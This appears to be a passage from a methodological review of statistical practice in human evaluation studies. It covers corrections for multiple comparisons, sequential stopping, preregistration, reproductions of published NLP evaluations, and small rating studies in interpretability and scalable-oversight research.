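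They offer two ways to calculate the p-value for "at least u of N". The Bonferroni version multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by N − u + 1. In the example with six kinds of prompt, this gives 0.018 for at least one, 0.045 for at least two and 0.104 for at least three, so the researchers can claim at least two. Fisher's version combines all the p-values from the u-th smallest upwards. It supports a claim of at least four, but doesn't identify which ones.

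Fisher's version requires independent tests. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no true differences, about two thirds of them correlated within groups. Fisher's version wrongly found a difference in 23% of the runs and the Bonferroni version in 5%. In a small rating study, the same few people usually judge every kind of prompt, so the Bonferroni version is the safer choice.

In one example with real data, Dror and colleagues compare two programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, in 23 languages. Eleven languages have p-values below 0.05, and six remain after Holm's procedure. The paper presents these as counts of languages in which one program outperforms the other, but its detailed results show that three of the six favour one program and three favour the other. The correction reduced the number of false positives, but a reader who saw only "six of 23" would still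 think the same program was better in all six.

### What to correct for

A policy of correcting every family of tests is hard to apply because it is hard to say which tests form a family. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* reviews this problem, including the cases of studies with clearly distinct parts and new tests on data that others have already analysed. Always correcting also reduces power and may encourage researchers to split a project into several papers. If the company published its 30 comparisons as five papers with six tests each, the Bonferroni limit would rise from 0.0017 to 0.0083 with no change in the evidence.

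Researchers can instead name one primary outcome beforehand, such as the gap in candour between B and A, test it at the usual 5% level, and report everything else as exploratory. This does not reduce power, but it requires discipline. If they find no difference in candour but a p-value of 0.01 for clarity, they have to report an inconclusive main result and leave clarity to be tested in another study.

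Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reject the focus on false positives and recommend estimating all the differences together in a hierarchical model. The model treats the true differences as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards the average, especially when the estimates are noisy. Classical corrections leave the estimates unchanged and widen the intervals.

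For example, suppose B's average advantage over six kinds of prompt is 0.04, and its estimated advantage on poems is 0.14 with a standard error of 0.05. If the true advantages vary between kinds of prompt with a standard deviation of 0.03, the model reduces the estimate for poems to about 0.07. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the estimate falls only to 0.13. This adjustment reduces the exaggeration of striking results, which a stricter significance threshold makes worse.

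*Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* overstates the power of this approach by calling it "undiminished". When the model shrinks differences between systems towards zero, fewer intervals exclude zero than without adjustment. The estimate of how much the true advantages vary is also rough, because it rests on only six kinds of prompt. And if all three raters happen to like B's style, every estimate rises together and the model cannot correct for it.

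For a study with few raters, a single primary comparison is usually the most practical choice, because the study can't meet significance thresholds corrected for multiple comparisons. Holm's procedure is reasonable for a handful of further claims, and a hierarchical model becomes more attractive with dozens of similar comparisons.

### Collecting ratings until the result is significant

Testing the same comparison repeatedly as ratings arrive raises the false-positive rate, as testing many comparisons does. Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, describes the common habit of collecting data until p drops below 0.05. Estimates fluctuate as data accumulate, so researchers who stop at a low p-value but continue after a high one have several chances to get a significant result by luck. If two systems are equal and researchers test after every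 20 prompts up to 100, they will find a significant difference at some point about 14% of the time. With 20 equally spaced looks the rate is about 25%, and with no limit on the number of looks it approaches 100%.

Group sequential tests let researchers look at the data early if they fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter significance threshold. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at each look, 0.029 for two looks and 0.022 for three. The O'Brien-Fleming version uses a very strict threshold at first and a looser one later. With two looks, the thresholds are 0.005 and 0.048, so researchers lose little power if they do not stop early.

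Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, tried early stopping on machine translation. They used 4,004 comparisons between pairs of systems from Microsoft, with about 1,200 judgments per pair on a scale from 0 to 100. In their basic scheme, researchers first test for a difference after 600 judgments. If p is below 0.029, they stop and declare a winner. If p is above 0.5, they stop for futility, because the full study is unlikely to find a difference. Otherwise they collect the other 600 judgments and test again at 0.029.

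The futility rule stops half of all comparisons between equal systems at the first look. It would also stop about 9% of comparisons where the true difference is just large enough for a fixed study of 1,200 judgments to detect 80% of the time.

Wei and colleagues measured the benefit by repeatedly drawing judgments from their data and applying a version with three looks. This version matched the average power of a fixed study of 1,200 judgments with about 990, or 18% fewer. With three times the budget, the gain in efficiency was about 27%. Most of the benefit came from the futility rule, which saved judgments on nearly equal systems. Early stopping for significance alone helped only slightly.

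The size of the saving depends on how different the systems are. The simulation treated every observed difference as the true one, although noise makes observed differences too large on average. For English to French, the median observed difference was 1.2 points, while the smallest difference the evaluations could reliably detect was about 3.8 points. Nearly equal systems may therefore be more common than they were in the simulation, which would lead to more futility stops and fewer significant results.

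Stopping a small rating study early also makes its result more exaggerated. If the researchers in the invented study checked the results after 50 prompts, they would need a gap of about 0.077 to stop under Pocock's rule. A true advantage of 0.05 could therefore end the study early only if the observed gap were at least 50% larger than the true one. Each new batch of ratings should come from new raters.

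### Choices that nobody counts as tests

Researchers can also get several chances at significance without deliberately running extra tests. The three raters mentioned earlier had gaps between B and A of 0.17, 0.01 and −0.03, for an average of 0.05. The researchers could give a reasonable-sounding case for dropping the third rater as inattentive, which would raise the average to 0.09, or the first as an outlier, which would lower it to −0.01.

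Researchers have similar freedom in how they merge scale points. Suppose 20% of A's replies get a 4 for candour and 20% get a 5, while 45% of B's get a 4 and 10% get a 5. B has more candid replies if "candid" means at least 4 (55% to 40%), but A has more if it means 5 (20% to 10%). Researchers can also remove "unclear" prompts after seeing the ratings, or change which quality they present as the main one. These choices can bias results even when researchers are honest, because people look harder for errors when a result surprises them.

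In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024), Thomson, Reiter and Belz report flaws in every experiment they had selected for repetition. Some researchers had excluded participants or responses ad hoc, some had loaded the wrong system outputs for raters to judge, and some had published numbers that did not match their data. A written plan helps with the exclusions, but the other two errors need better checks of the code and results.

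*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far such choices can move a result. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. It covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question, rule for outliers and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Some of that range probably reflects real differences between models, so it probably overstates the effect of analysis choices alone. But a researcher who reported only three models that agreed would appear to have a robust finding.

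Vaccaro argues that the cost of human participants limits this kind of search. In rating studies, that is only partly true. New ratings cost money, but researchers can reanalyse existing ratings and try different prompts before any rater sees the outputs, both for free.

### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, methods and analysis, with a time stamp, on a public site before collecting the data. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed it for computational linguistics and drafted questions for different kinds of papers. In the general form it discusses, researchers state the main outcome, the exact analysis, the rules for exclusions, and the sample size or what will determine it. For studies in which people look for errors in outputs, the paper adds questions about how to sample the outputs, how many judges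 there will be and whether they are trained. Researchers may depart from the plan if they report and explain the change.

They also recommend registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and a journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. This also addresses publication bias, which ordinary preregistration does not, because researchers can register a study and never publish it.

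*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) raises several objections to preregistration. Researchers can explore a dataset first and then "predict" what they found. They may choose safe hypotheses, or become more attached to an idea after defending it in public. Søgaard and colleagues would require it only for confirmatory research in areas where a false positive could do serious harm, such as medicine or law.

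The objection about existing data is weaker for human ratings, because the ratings do not exist until someone collects them. But the model outputs may already exist, and researchers who have read them can guess which prompts favour B. Registering the rule for drawing prompts before generating any outputs would prevent this. The concern about safe hypotheses is harder to answer, although researchers can still report unplanned findings as exploratory.

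Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, set out a detailed protocol for testing whether language models treat Iraq's social and religious groups alike. They registered it on 29 October 2026, before running any model. It specifies four hypotheses, applies Holm's procedure within declared families of tests, and counts a hypothesis as supported for a model only if the result is significant in two complete runs.

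The researchers also set the budget for human ratings before the list of test items is final, then cut the number of items to fit, so the number of ratings cannot depend on the results. With twelve models, two raters would judge 7,200 responses each, which takes about 576 hours in total. The plan specifies what to cut, and in which order, if that is too much, down to about 360 hours.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily's power figures are less convincing because they use an uncorrected 5% threshold. For the test of whether a model refuses requests about one group more often than another, they expect about 15 pairs of requests in which the model refuses only one. They calculate 80% power if 84% of those refusals concern the same group. But the Holm correction for this hypothesis covers every combination of model and social category, such as region. With twelve models and a single category, the strictest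 threshold is already 0.0042, where power is only about 28%, and each further category lowers the threshold. The result must also be significant in both runs.

### Evidence that preregistration changes results

The most direct test in this field concerns language models as annotators, not human raters. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) studies researchers who adjust a model's instructions until it gives the result they want. It proposes registering the instructions and then using the next eligible model released, which nobody could have tried beforehand.

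Researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models in two tasks with no true effect. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. In the other, they judged which of two days of food logs had fewer calories. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food logs. In the researchers' own preregistered run, six of seven false effects disappeared.

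Many of these false effects may have been due to chance. In the food task, a result counted as false evidence if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A fair coin would reach that threshold 31% of the time, and 24% of the valid results across all models and configurations reached it. Among configurations that had just reached it on one model, 27% did so again on the next, hardly more than the overall rate. The experiment is good evidence that chance results tend to vanish in fresh data, but weaker evidence on whether the protocol would stop a prompt that reliably biases every model.

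The evidence from psychology is broader but indirect. Vaccaro cites several studies in which preregistered research reported smaller effects and more null results than other research. We would expect this if preregistration reduced selective reporting. But researchers choose whether to preregister, and those who do may also run larger studies or test less certain ideas.

A similar comparison for human ratings of language models would need a reasonable number of preregistered studies. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the main archive of computational linguistics that mentioned preregistration, and just two of those reported preregistered work of their own. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a preregistered study of software that classifies conflicts between Chinese laws, still describes the practice as uncommon in the field.

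## Repeating published human evaluations

A registered plan keeps researchers from adapting their analysis to the data, but it can't show whether other raters would give the same result. Running the study again tests this directly. An experiment is repeatable if others can run it again with the same design, which is not possible for most published human evaluations. Its result is reproducible if the new run gives the same finding.

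### The search for repeatable studies

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that outsiders could repeat about 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with the authors' help. They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 in the ACL conference and the journal TACL that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They kept 116 after removing those without a new human evaluation and about 15 that would have been too expensive or difficult to repeat, for instance because the raters had to be doctors.

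For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) emailed each of the 116 papers' authors up to three times, asking for the outputs that raters had seen, the rating form, details about the raters and the cost. Only 39% replied, and 20 authors supplied enough information to continue. Many of the others had been graduate students who had since moved on, and nobody had kept the files.

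Twenty papers are 17% of the total, so "about 20%" is rounded up. Five of the 20 were still missing some details after several rounds of questions, so the share with complete information falls to 13%. The true share could be higher, because some of the 71 authors who never replied may have had all the details.

As a check, the team drew 20 papers at random from a larger set of 631 and used only public information. One paper (5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 24%) provided both the outputs and the rating form, so the check confirms that the share is low but not the exact figure. Across the 26 experiments in the 20 papers, the number of raters was clear in 14, and whether raters had received proper instructions was clear in only three.

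### ReproHum and ReproNLP

The search was the first stage of ReproHum, a project in which more than 20 laboratories repeated published human evaluations. The project initially chose six experiments, but five turned out to have flaws. It then switched to a larger set, corrected the experiments where necessary, and planned to have two laboratories repeat each one. Many of the results appeared through ReproNLP, a yearly exercise that was also open to other teams and probably ended with its 2025 edition.

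Each experiment covers one quality criterion on one dataset, so a laboratory might repeat only the readability ratings from a paper that also rated relevance. The laboratories follow a common protocol. They use the original outputs, fill in a datasheet before collecting ratings, send questions to the project's coordinators instead of the original authors, and do not discuss the work with the other laboratory. If a detail of the original is unclear, the coordinators choose a solution for both laboratories. In 2023 the organisers still tried to match every detail, but they gave this up as infeasible and argued that a sound evaluation should be robust to minor differences.

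The experiments come from authors who answered emails and still had their files. They may have been more careful than most, so their results may hold up better than the average published result.

### How to measure whether a result held up

The organisers use three main measures. The first, CV*, measures how far apart a system's scores from two or more studies are. It is 100 times the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, with a correction for small samples. For two scores on a scale that starts at zero, this is almost exactly 100 times the gap between them divided by their mean. On a scale from 1 to 5, 1 is first subtracted from each score. If a system scored 4.71 originally and 3.85 in the repetition, the shifted scores are 3.71 and 2.85, the gap is 0.86, the mean is 3.28, and CV* is 26. The organisers average CV* over the systems and call values up to about 10 good, values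 up to about 30 medium, and higher values poor.

The second measure is rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, which is 1 if both studies put the systems in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. The third is the share of system pairs that keep their order. Both measures are coarse when there are few systems. Two unrelated studies would put three systems in the same order one time in six, and two systems in the same order half the time.

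A more serious problem is that CV* depends on where the scores lie on the scale. In one experiment that counted repetitions in generated text, a system had none in the original study and 13 in the new one, for a CV* of 199.4. Another system went from none to nine and got the same 199.4, which is the highest possible value for two studies. CV* also depends on what is counted. In August and colleagues' study of scientific definitions, CV* is 58.7 for the percentage of definitions with errors but about 43 for the percentage without errors, using the same data.

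### The 2025 results

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repetitions of six studies from 2021 and 2022. The table lists each original study by its authors.

| Original study | What raters judged | Raters in the repetition | CV* | System pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
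| Hosking and Lapata | Which paraphrase is closer in meaning | 120 in each laboratory | 4.81 and 5.05 | 6 of 6 in both |
| Yao and colleagues | Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif and colleagues | Whether rewritten sentences keep their meaning | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Gu and colleagues | Overall quality of summaries | 4 in each laboratory | 43.46 and 23.25 | 1 of 1 and 0 of 1 |
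| August and colleagues | Factual errors in definitions | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

In the study by Bai and colleagues, raters picked the best and the worst of four summaries. A system's score is the share of times it was best minus the share of times it was worst. No score moved by more than 0.02 in the repetition, and CV* was the lowest for any human evaluation in the series. The format partly explains this. Every "best" comes with a "worst", so the four scores always sum to zero, and strict raters cannot lower them all. Calculating CV* also requires adding 1 to every score, so a gap of 0.02 is divided by about 1. Still, the two closest systems, at −0.13 and −0.18, kept their order with only seven raters.

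The readability study by Yao and colleagues used direct ratings from 1 to 5, and its scores moved together. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports that a second team had repeated the study a year earlier.

| | Original | 2024 repetition | 2025 repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |
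| Human-written text | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| New system's lead over the older one | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Mean CV* | | 4.79 | 25.85 |

The systems rank in the same order in all three studies. The 2025 raters were stricter with everything, which gives a mediocre CV*, but they came close to reproducing the new system's original lead. The 2024 raters gave scores much closer to the original ones, which gives an excellent CV*, but they found only about half the lead. For comparing two systems, the 2025 repetition arguably confirmed the original better. Raters' general harshness worsens CV*, although it cancels out when the two systems' scores are compared.

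Li, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0033-3*, repeated an evaluation of the fluency of scientific definitions and also found lower scores than the original but the same ranking of systems. Each study had only two raters, but both laboratories that repeated the evaluation reproduced the original ranking, probably because the systems were far apart, with original scores of 3.71, 3.20 and 2.33 on a scale from 1 to 4.

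### Two repetitions of the DExperts study

DExperts (2021) compared its method for steering a language model away from toxic text with four alternatives, using 240 pairs of texts for each comparison. For each pair, three crowd workers chose which text was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more on topic, or rated the two equal. Laboratories at Heriot-Watt University and the University of Santiago de Compostela repeated the fluency ratings with 96 and 90 raters respectively.

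The table shows DExperts' lead in fluency, which is the percentage of choices for DExperts minus the percentage for the alternative. The percentage of "equal" answers is in brackets.

| Alternative | Original | Heriot-Watt | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 (40%) | +1 (23%) | +2 (32%) |
| DAPT | −9 (39%) | +2 (19%) | −11 (29%) |
| PPLM | +6 (33%) | +14 (19%) | +6 (28%) |
| GeDi | +8 (35%) | +10 (20%) | +1 (29%) |

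Belz and Thomson take the most common answer in each row as the finding, and by this standard each laboratory confirmed only two of the four findings. But the most common answer in the first two rows of the original was "equal", which raters in both repetitions used less. The leads look more consistent, since Santiago found the same direction in all three comparisons where the original had a lead, and Heriot-Watt did in two of them. Neither standard is wrong, but a reader who sees only "two of four" would underestimate how similar the results are.

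The Santiago team (González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues, 2024, *ReproHum #0927-3*) also repeated the ratings of toxicity, which the method was mainly meant to reduce. The original paper concluded that raters picked DExperts as less toxic more often than they picked each of the four alternatives. The team could confirm this for only two of them.

| Alternative | Original lead of DExperts as "less toxic" | Lead in Santiago |
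|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +10 | +5 |
| PPLM | +9 | +9 |
| GeDi | +4 | 0 |
| DAPT | +3 | −8 |

The two leads that disappeared were the small ones. Even if all 720 ratings per comparison had been independent, the standard error of each lead would have been about two percentage points, so neither was significant. The original study therefore gave only weak support to the claim about "every" alternative. The swing of 11 points against DAPT is harder to explain by chance, although the ratings were not independent because each rater judged 32 pairs. The raters also came from a different crowdsourcing site. González-Corbelle and colleagues concluded that the evaluation can be considered reproducible because they found no major differences. That conclusion is reasonable for the scores as a whole but not for the headline claim about toxicity.

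### What a failed repetition means

A repetition can reverse the original result even if both teams did everything right. Suppose the true difference between two systems equals one standard error of each study's estimate. Each study then has an 84% chance of favouring the better system. Two independent studies agree if both are right (0.84 × 0.84) or both are wrong (0.16 × 0.16), which adds up to about 73%, so about 27% of repetitions would reverse the winner.

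| True difference, in standard errors | Power of each study | Two studies favour the same system | An original and two repetitions all favour the same system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% (false positives) | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 57% | 36% |
| 1 | 17% | 73% | 60% |
| 2 | 52% | 96% | 93% |
| 2.8 | 80% | over 99% | 99% |

Repeating a well-powered study will usually produce the same winner, but repeating an underpowered one may not. Agreement on significance is much less likely. If two studies each have 80% power, both will find a significant difference only 64% of the time, and just one will 32% of the time.

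The calculation assumes that each study draws new raters and new items. ReproNLP laboratories reuse the original outputs, so a selection of items that happens to favour one system favours it in every study. The studies should therefore agree more often than the table indicates, at least if their procedures are the same. For the same reason, a successful repetition shows that other raters reach the same conclusion about those outputs, but it is weak evidence that they would do so for new ones.

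Gu and colleagues compared two summarisation systems, MemSum and NeuSum, on 63 pairs of summaries and found that MemSum was better. Two laboratories repeated the study. The one in Dublin confirmed the result, but the one in Bielefeld found the opposite, a reversal that chance could explain.

| | Original | Dublin | Bielefeld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of MemSum (lower is better) | 1.38 | 1.27 | 1.49 |
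| Average rank of NeuSum | 1.57 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| MemSum's share of choices, without ties | 60% | about 55% | 48% |

The original 60% was 36 choices against 24. Junker (2025) tested this result in *ReproHum #0729-04*, the report on the Bielefeld repetition, and found it was not significant (p = 0.12). The observed gap was about one and a half standard errors. MemSum was the original authors' own system, and authors tend to feature comparisons that their system wins, so the true gap was probably smaller. If it was one standard error, there was about a 40% chance that at least one of two repetitions would disagree with the original.

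The table also suggests that the two laboratories disagreed less than their verdicts imply. MemSum's lead in average rank was 0.19 in the original study, 0.06 in Dublin, which "confirmed" the result, and −0.03 in Bielefeld, which "failed" to confirm it. Dublin's lead was therefore closer to Bielefeld's than to the original. Dublin also had the worse CV*, 43 compared with 23 in Bielefeld, because its average ranks were lower for both systems. Those averages imply that about 40% of the Dublin comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 5% in the other two studies.

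Junker gives plausible reasons why the task was difficult. The texts were medical, the raters were students of computational linguistics and related fields, and in more than half of the pairs the two summaries shared at least five of their seven sentences. The four raters chose MemSum between 45% and 53% of the time, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.17). The original interface also let raters skip difficult pairs, whereas the Bielefeld one forced a choice. But chance alone could explain a reversal this small. The original study had 60 untied judgments. By Lee's rule, it would have needed about 260 for a 90% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, and about 1,050 for one of 55%.

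Chance in the choice of items cannot explain why the repetition of August and colleagues' study of factual errors failed. In the original, both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's. With 100 definitions per system, this gap is more than eight standard errors. In the repetition, the figures were 57% and 54%. The two new raters found errors in most definitions, whichever system wrote them. At least one of them found an error in 78% of the definitions from each of the three systems.

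The two pairs of raters must have applied different standards or worked with different care. The results do not show which pair was right, although language models that the organisers used as a check gave results consistent with the original. The original gap was highly significant in a test across definitions, but such a test treats the two raters as fixed, so it does not account for how the gap might vary with other raters.

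The repetition of Reif and colleagues' study kept the order of only six of the 15 pairs of systems, and the other nine include both kinds of failure. Five of the nine contradict the original result, because they involve one system that fell from the highest score, 90 out of 100, to the lowest, 46. In the other four, the original scores were less than 1.5 points apart, so there was hardly an order to reproduce. The share of pairs that keep their order counts both kinds of failure equally. A better comparison would report the difference between each pair of systems in both studies, with confidence intervals, and test whether the two differences are compatible.

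### What reproducible evaluations have in common

Belz and colleagues combined the results from 2023 to 2025, which cover 26 sets, each containing an original experiment and one or two repetitions. They note that CV* tended to be lower in sets with more raters, few response options, and relative judgments, in which raters compare outputs instead of scoring each one. They also note that simpler tasks gave more consistent results.

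CV* was most clearly related to the number of raters. Of the 14 sets in which every study with a known number of raters had at least seven, 13 had a CV* below 23. Of the 11 sets with at most six raters, only three did, and all three came from one original paper with three raters. Statistical theory predicts this pattern, because average harshness varies less between larger groups of raters.

The evidence that sets with fewer response options are more reproducible is weaker than it first appears. The organisers write that seven of the eight sets with a CV* below 11 had three options or fewer, but their table lists nine sets below 11, so the share is seven of nine (78%). Among all 26 sets, 17 (65%) had three options or fewer, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

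Relative judgments had an average CV* of 16, compared with 23 for direct ratings. A few very poor results among the direct ratings produce this difference, and direct ratings had a slightly better median (18.2, compared with 20.5). Relative judgments also have a built-in advantage on this measure, because raters who have to choose between systems cannot be harsh to all of them.

These comparisons are uncontrolled. The 26 sets come from fewer than 20 papers and differ in many ways. The experiments with two raters include difficult tasks such as checking scientific facts and counting repetitions, while in most of those with a hundred raters, crowd workers made a simple choice. The effect of the number of raters therefore cannot be separated from that of the task. ReproHum originally planned a balanced design to separate the two, with equal numbers of experiments for different combinations of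 rater numbers, task difficulty, and training or expertise, but it found too few usable experiments to fill all the combinations.

Repeating the same experiment is more informative because the task stays the same. The 2024 and 2025 reports include eight experiments that two teams repeated. In five, both teams confirmed the same share of the original findings. The other three, including the comparison of MemSum and NeuSum, had only three or four raters per study. In one of these, a ranking of three systems that explain fact-checkers' verdicts, one team confirmed the order of all three pairs and the other confirmed only one. A single repetition of a small study can therefore be as misleading as the original. A repetition with many more raters than the original would be more useful, because its own result would be precise.

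### What researchers say about repetition

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, surveyed 149 researchers in language processing and machine learning in 2022, and another 149 with a similar mix of fields and career stages in 2024. In the second survey, 97% thought work in their field should be easy to recreate, but only 9% were happy with how their field dealt with reproducibility. Of the 120 who had tried to recreate other people's research in the previous five years, 42% said they always or frequently got broadly the same results. These answers cover all kinds of research, including experiments without human raters.

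Of the respondents, 57% agreed that others could easily recreate their work without contacting them, and 66% said they always or frequently published full details of their human evaluations, including the interface and instructions. But Mei and colleagues found that only 28% of papers from 2024 and 2025 showed the interface. The survey may have attracted people who care about reproducibility and report more than most, but some of them probably overestimate how much detail they publish.

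Thomson and colleagues found no significant change between the two surveys in the answers to any individual question about views or experience. When they grouped the answers, they found significant increases in attempts to recreate research and in awareness of the issue. The increase in practices that make a researcher's own work easier to repeat was not significant.

In the 2024 survey, 108 respondents had run a human evaluation in the previous five years, but only 36 of them had tried to recreate one. Of these 36, 26 had difficulty getting full details of the design, and 22 found some of the original conditions impossible to recreate. Among the 72 who had never tried, the most common reason was lack of time, and 23 thought such work would be difficult to publish. Nearly two thirds of all respondents said they would submit more repeat evaluations if conferences reserved places for them.

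## Small rating studies in alignment research, examined one by one

Repeating a study with many more raters is a good check on its result, but it is often impractical in AI alignment research. Only a few people may be able to judge the outputs, and their time is expensive. Researchers may also choose a small study because they only want to know whether an idea is worth pursuing, or because they expect an effect large enough to show up in a few ratings.

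High costs explain why a study is small but do not make its estimate more precise. An exploratory aim justifies weaker evidence only if the conclusion is also exploratory. A small sample can be enough when the effect is large, but a few raters may still see something that other people would not. Five studies from 2022 to 2026 show how well these defences of a small sample work in practice.

### One rater and a very large difference

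A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons in a neural network. Researchers extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activity from a few patterns at a time. They hope each pattern will stand for one recognisable thing, such as Hebrew text.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) asked whether features are easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in their small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

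Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored a random sample of features and neurons blind. For each, Jermyn formed a hypothesis about what it represented and scored that hypothesis out of 14, based on confidence in it, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the feature or neuron and the words that the feature or neuron made more likely. Jermyn scored weak and strong activations separately, because a neuron can seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at its strongest activations. Jermyn gave 412 scores to 162 features and neurons. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that Jermyn could not even guess what the typical neuron represented.

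Bricken and colleagues conclude that features are substantially more interpretable than neurons. In describing the experiment, they give no significance test or confidence interval and do not say how many of the 162 features and neurons were neurons, so only a rough estimate of its power is possible. Scores for the same feature are not independent, so the feature or neuron is a better unit of analysis than the single score. If the outcome is the share scoring above 8, the level they considered quite interpretable, the minimum detectable effect would be about 22 percentage points with 81 features and 81 neurons. It would be about 28 if only a fifth were neurons. The medians do not give these shares, but they suggest a much larger gap.

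The sample is therefore large enough to detect an effect of this size, at least in Jermyn's own ratings. With only one rater, the study can't show how much raters differ. Jermyn had also helped write the scoring rubric and probably recognised some neurons by their mixed meanings, which is what the scores measured.

Two other results make it unlikely that the verdict was purely personal. Claude, a language model from the authors' company, used written explanations to predict which words a feature or neuron would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside the company, trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model and could also interpret a significant fraction of its features, though he did not compare them with neurons in his comment on the paper.

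The result applies to most features of one very small model. Bricken and colleagues left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or rarely active. Other raters would probably also find features clearer than neurons, but they might not give the typical feature 12 points.

### A borderline result

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, where a much smaller difference was likely. The usual kind tends to underestimate how active features are. The new "gated" kind avoids this by determining which features are active separately from estimating how active they are. They used the rating study to test whether gated features are also easier to interpret.

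Five raters judged features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged features from Gemma-7B. Each rater judged one feature from each kind of autoencoder at every location studied in that model, except one rater, who judged two of each. This gave 342 features, each rated once as "no", "maybe" or "yes" for whether it was interpretable. Raters saw the features in random order and did not know which kind of autoencoder each came from. A technical problem revealed which features came from Gemma's attention layers, but it did not reveal the kind of autoencoder.

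Rajamanoharan and colleagues paired each gated feature with an ordinary one that the same rater had judged from the same location. They counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Across the 171 pairs, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided signed-rank test, which tests only whether gated features scored higher, gave p = 0.060.

The authors conclude that they can't definitively call gated features more interpretable, but that these are "at least comparable". This is a sound reading of the interval, because a lower end at zero is evidence against gated features being noticeably worse. In the abstract they make the stronger claim that the two kinds are "similarly interpretable", but the upper end of the interval allows gated features an advantage of 0.26, or 13% of the scale.

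The interval implies a standard error of about 0.08. With a one-sided test, the design had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.20 but about a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.13. An 80% chance of detecting 0.13 would have required roughly 390 pairs. If the p-value had been 0.045 instead of 0.060, the evidence would have been almost the same, but many researchers would have reported that gated features are more interpretable. A two-sided test of the same data would have given a p-value of about 0.12.

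The overall figure also combines three rather different results:

| Part of the model | Average advantage of gated features | 90% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (feed-forward) outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream (the running total that layers add to) | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

The result for MLP outputs would remain significant after a correction for three tests. But the paper reports 24 p-values across models, locations, layers and raters, and this one is tied for the smallest, so it is more useful as a hypothesis for a new study than as a finding. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave it in an appendix and do not base their conclusion on it. They claim no more than the evidence supports, so they can reasonably defend the analysis as exploratory.

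The paper calls the raters experts but does not say who they were, or how many of the five who judged Pythia also judged Gemma. The test treats all pairs as independent, although each rater supplied at least 12 of them. If raters differed in the average advantage they gave gated features, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would rise from 0.08 to about 0.10. The result therefore applies most directly to these raters and to features from the 27 locations in the two models.

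### Four people with an unreliable assistant

Interpretability scores cannot be checked against known correct answers. Research on scalable oversight, which is the supervision of AI systems that may know more than their supervisors, can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who chat with an unreliable AI assistant give better answers than people working alone or the assistant alone.

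The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. For each task, five people hired through a data-labelling company worked on the same 100 questions. They necessarily knew whether they had an assistant. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

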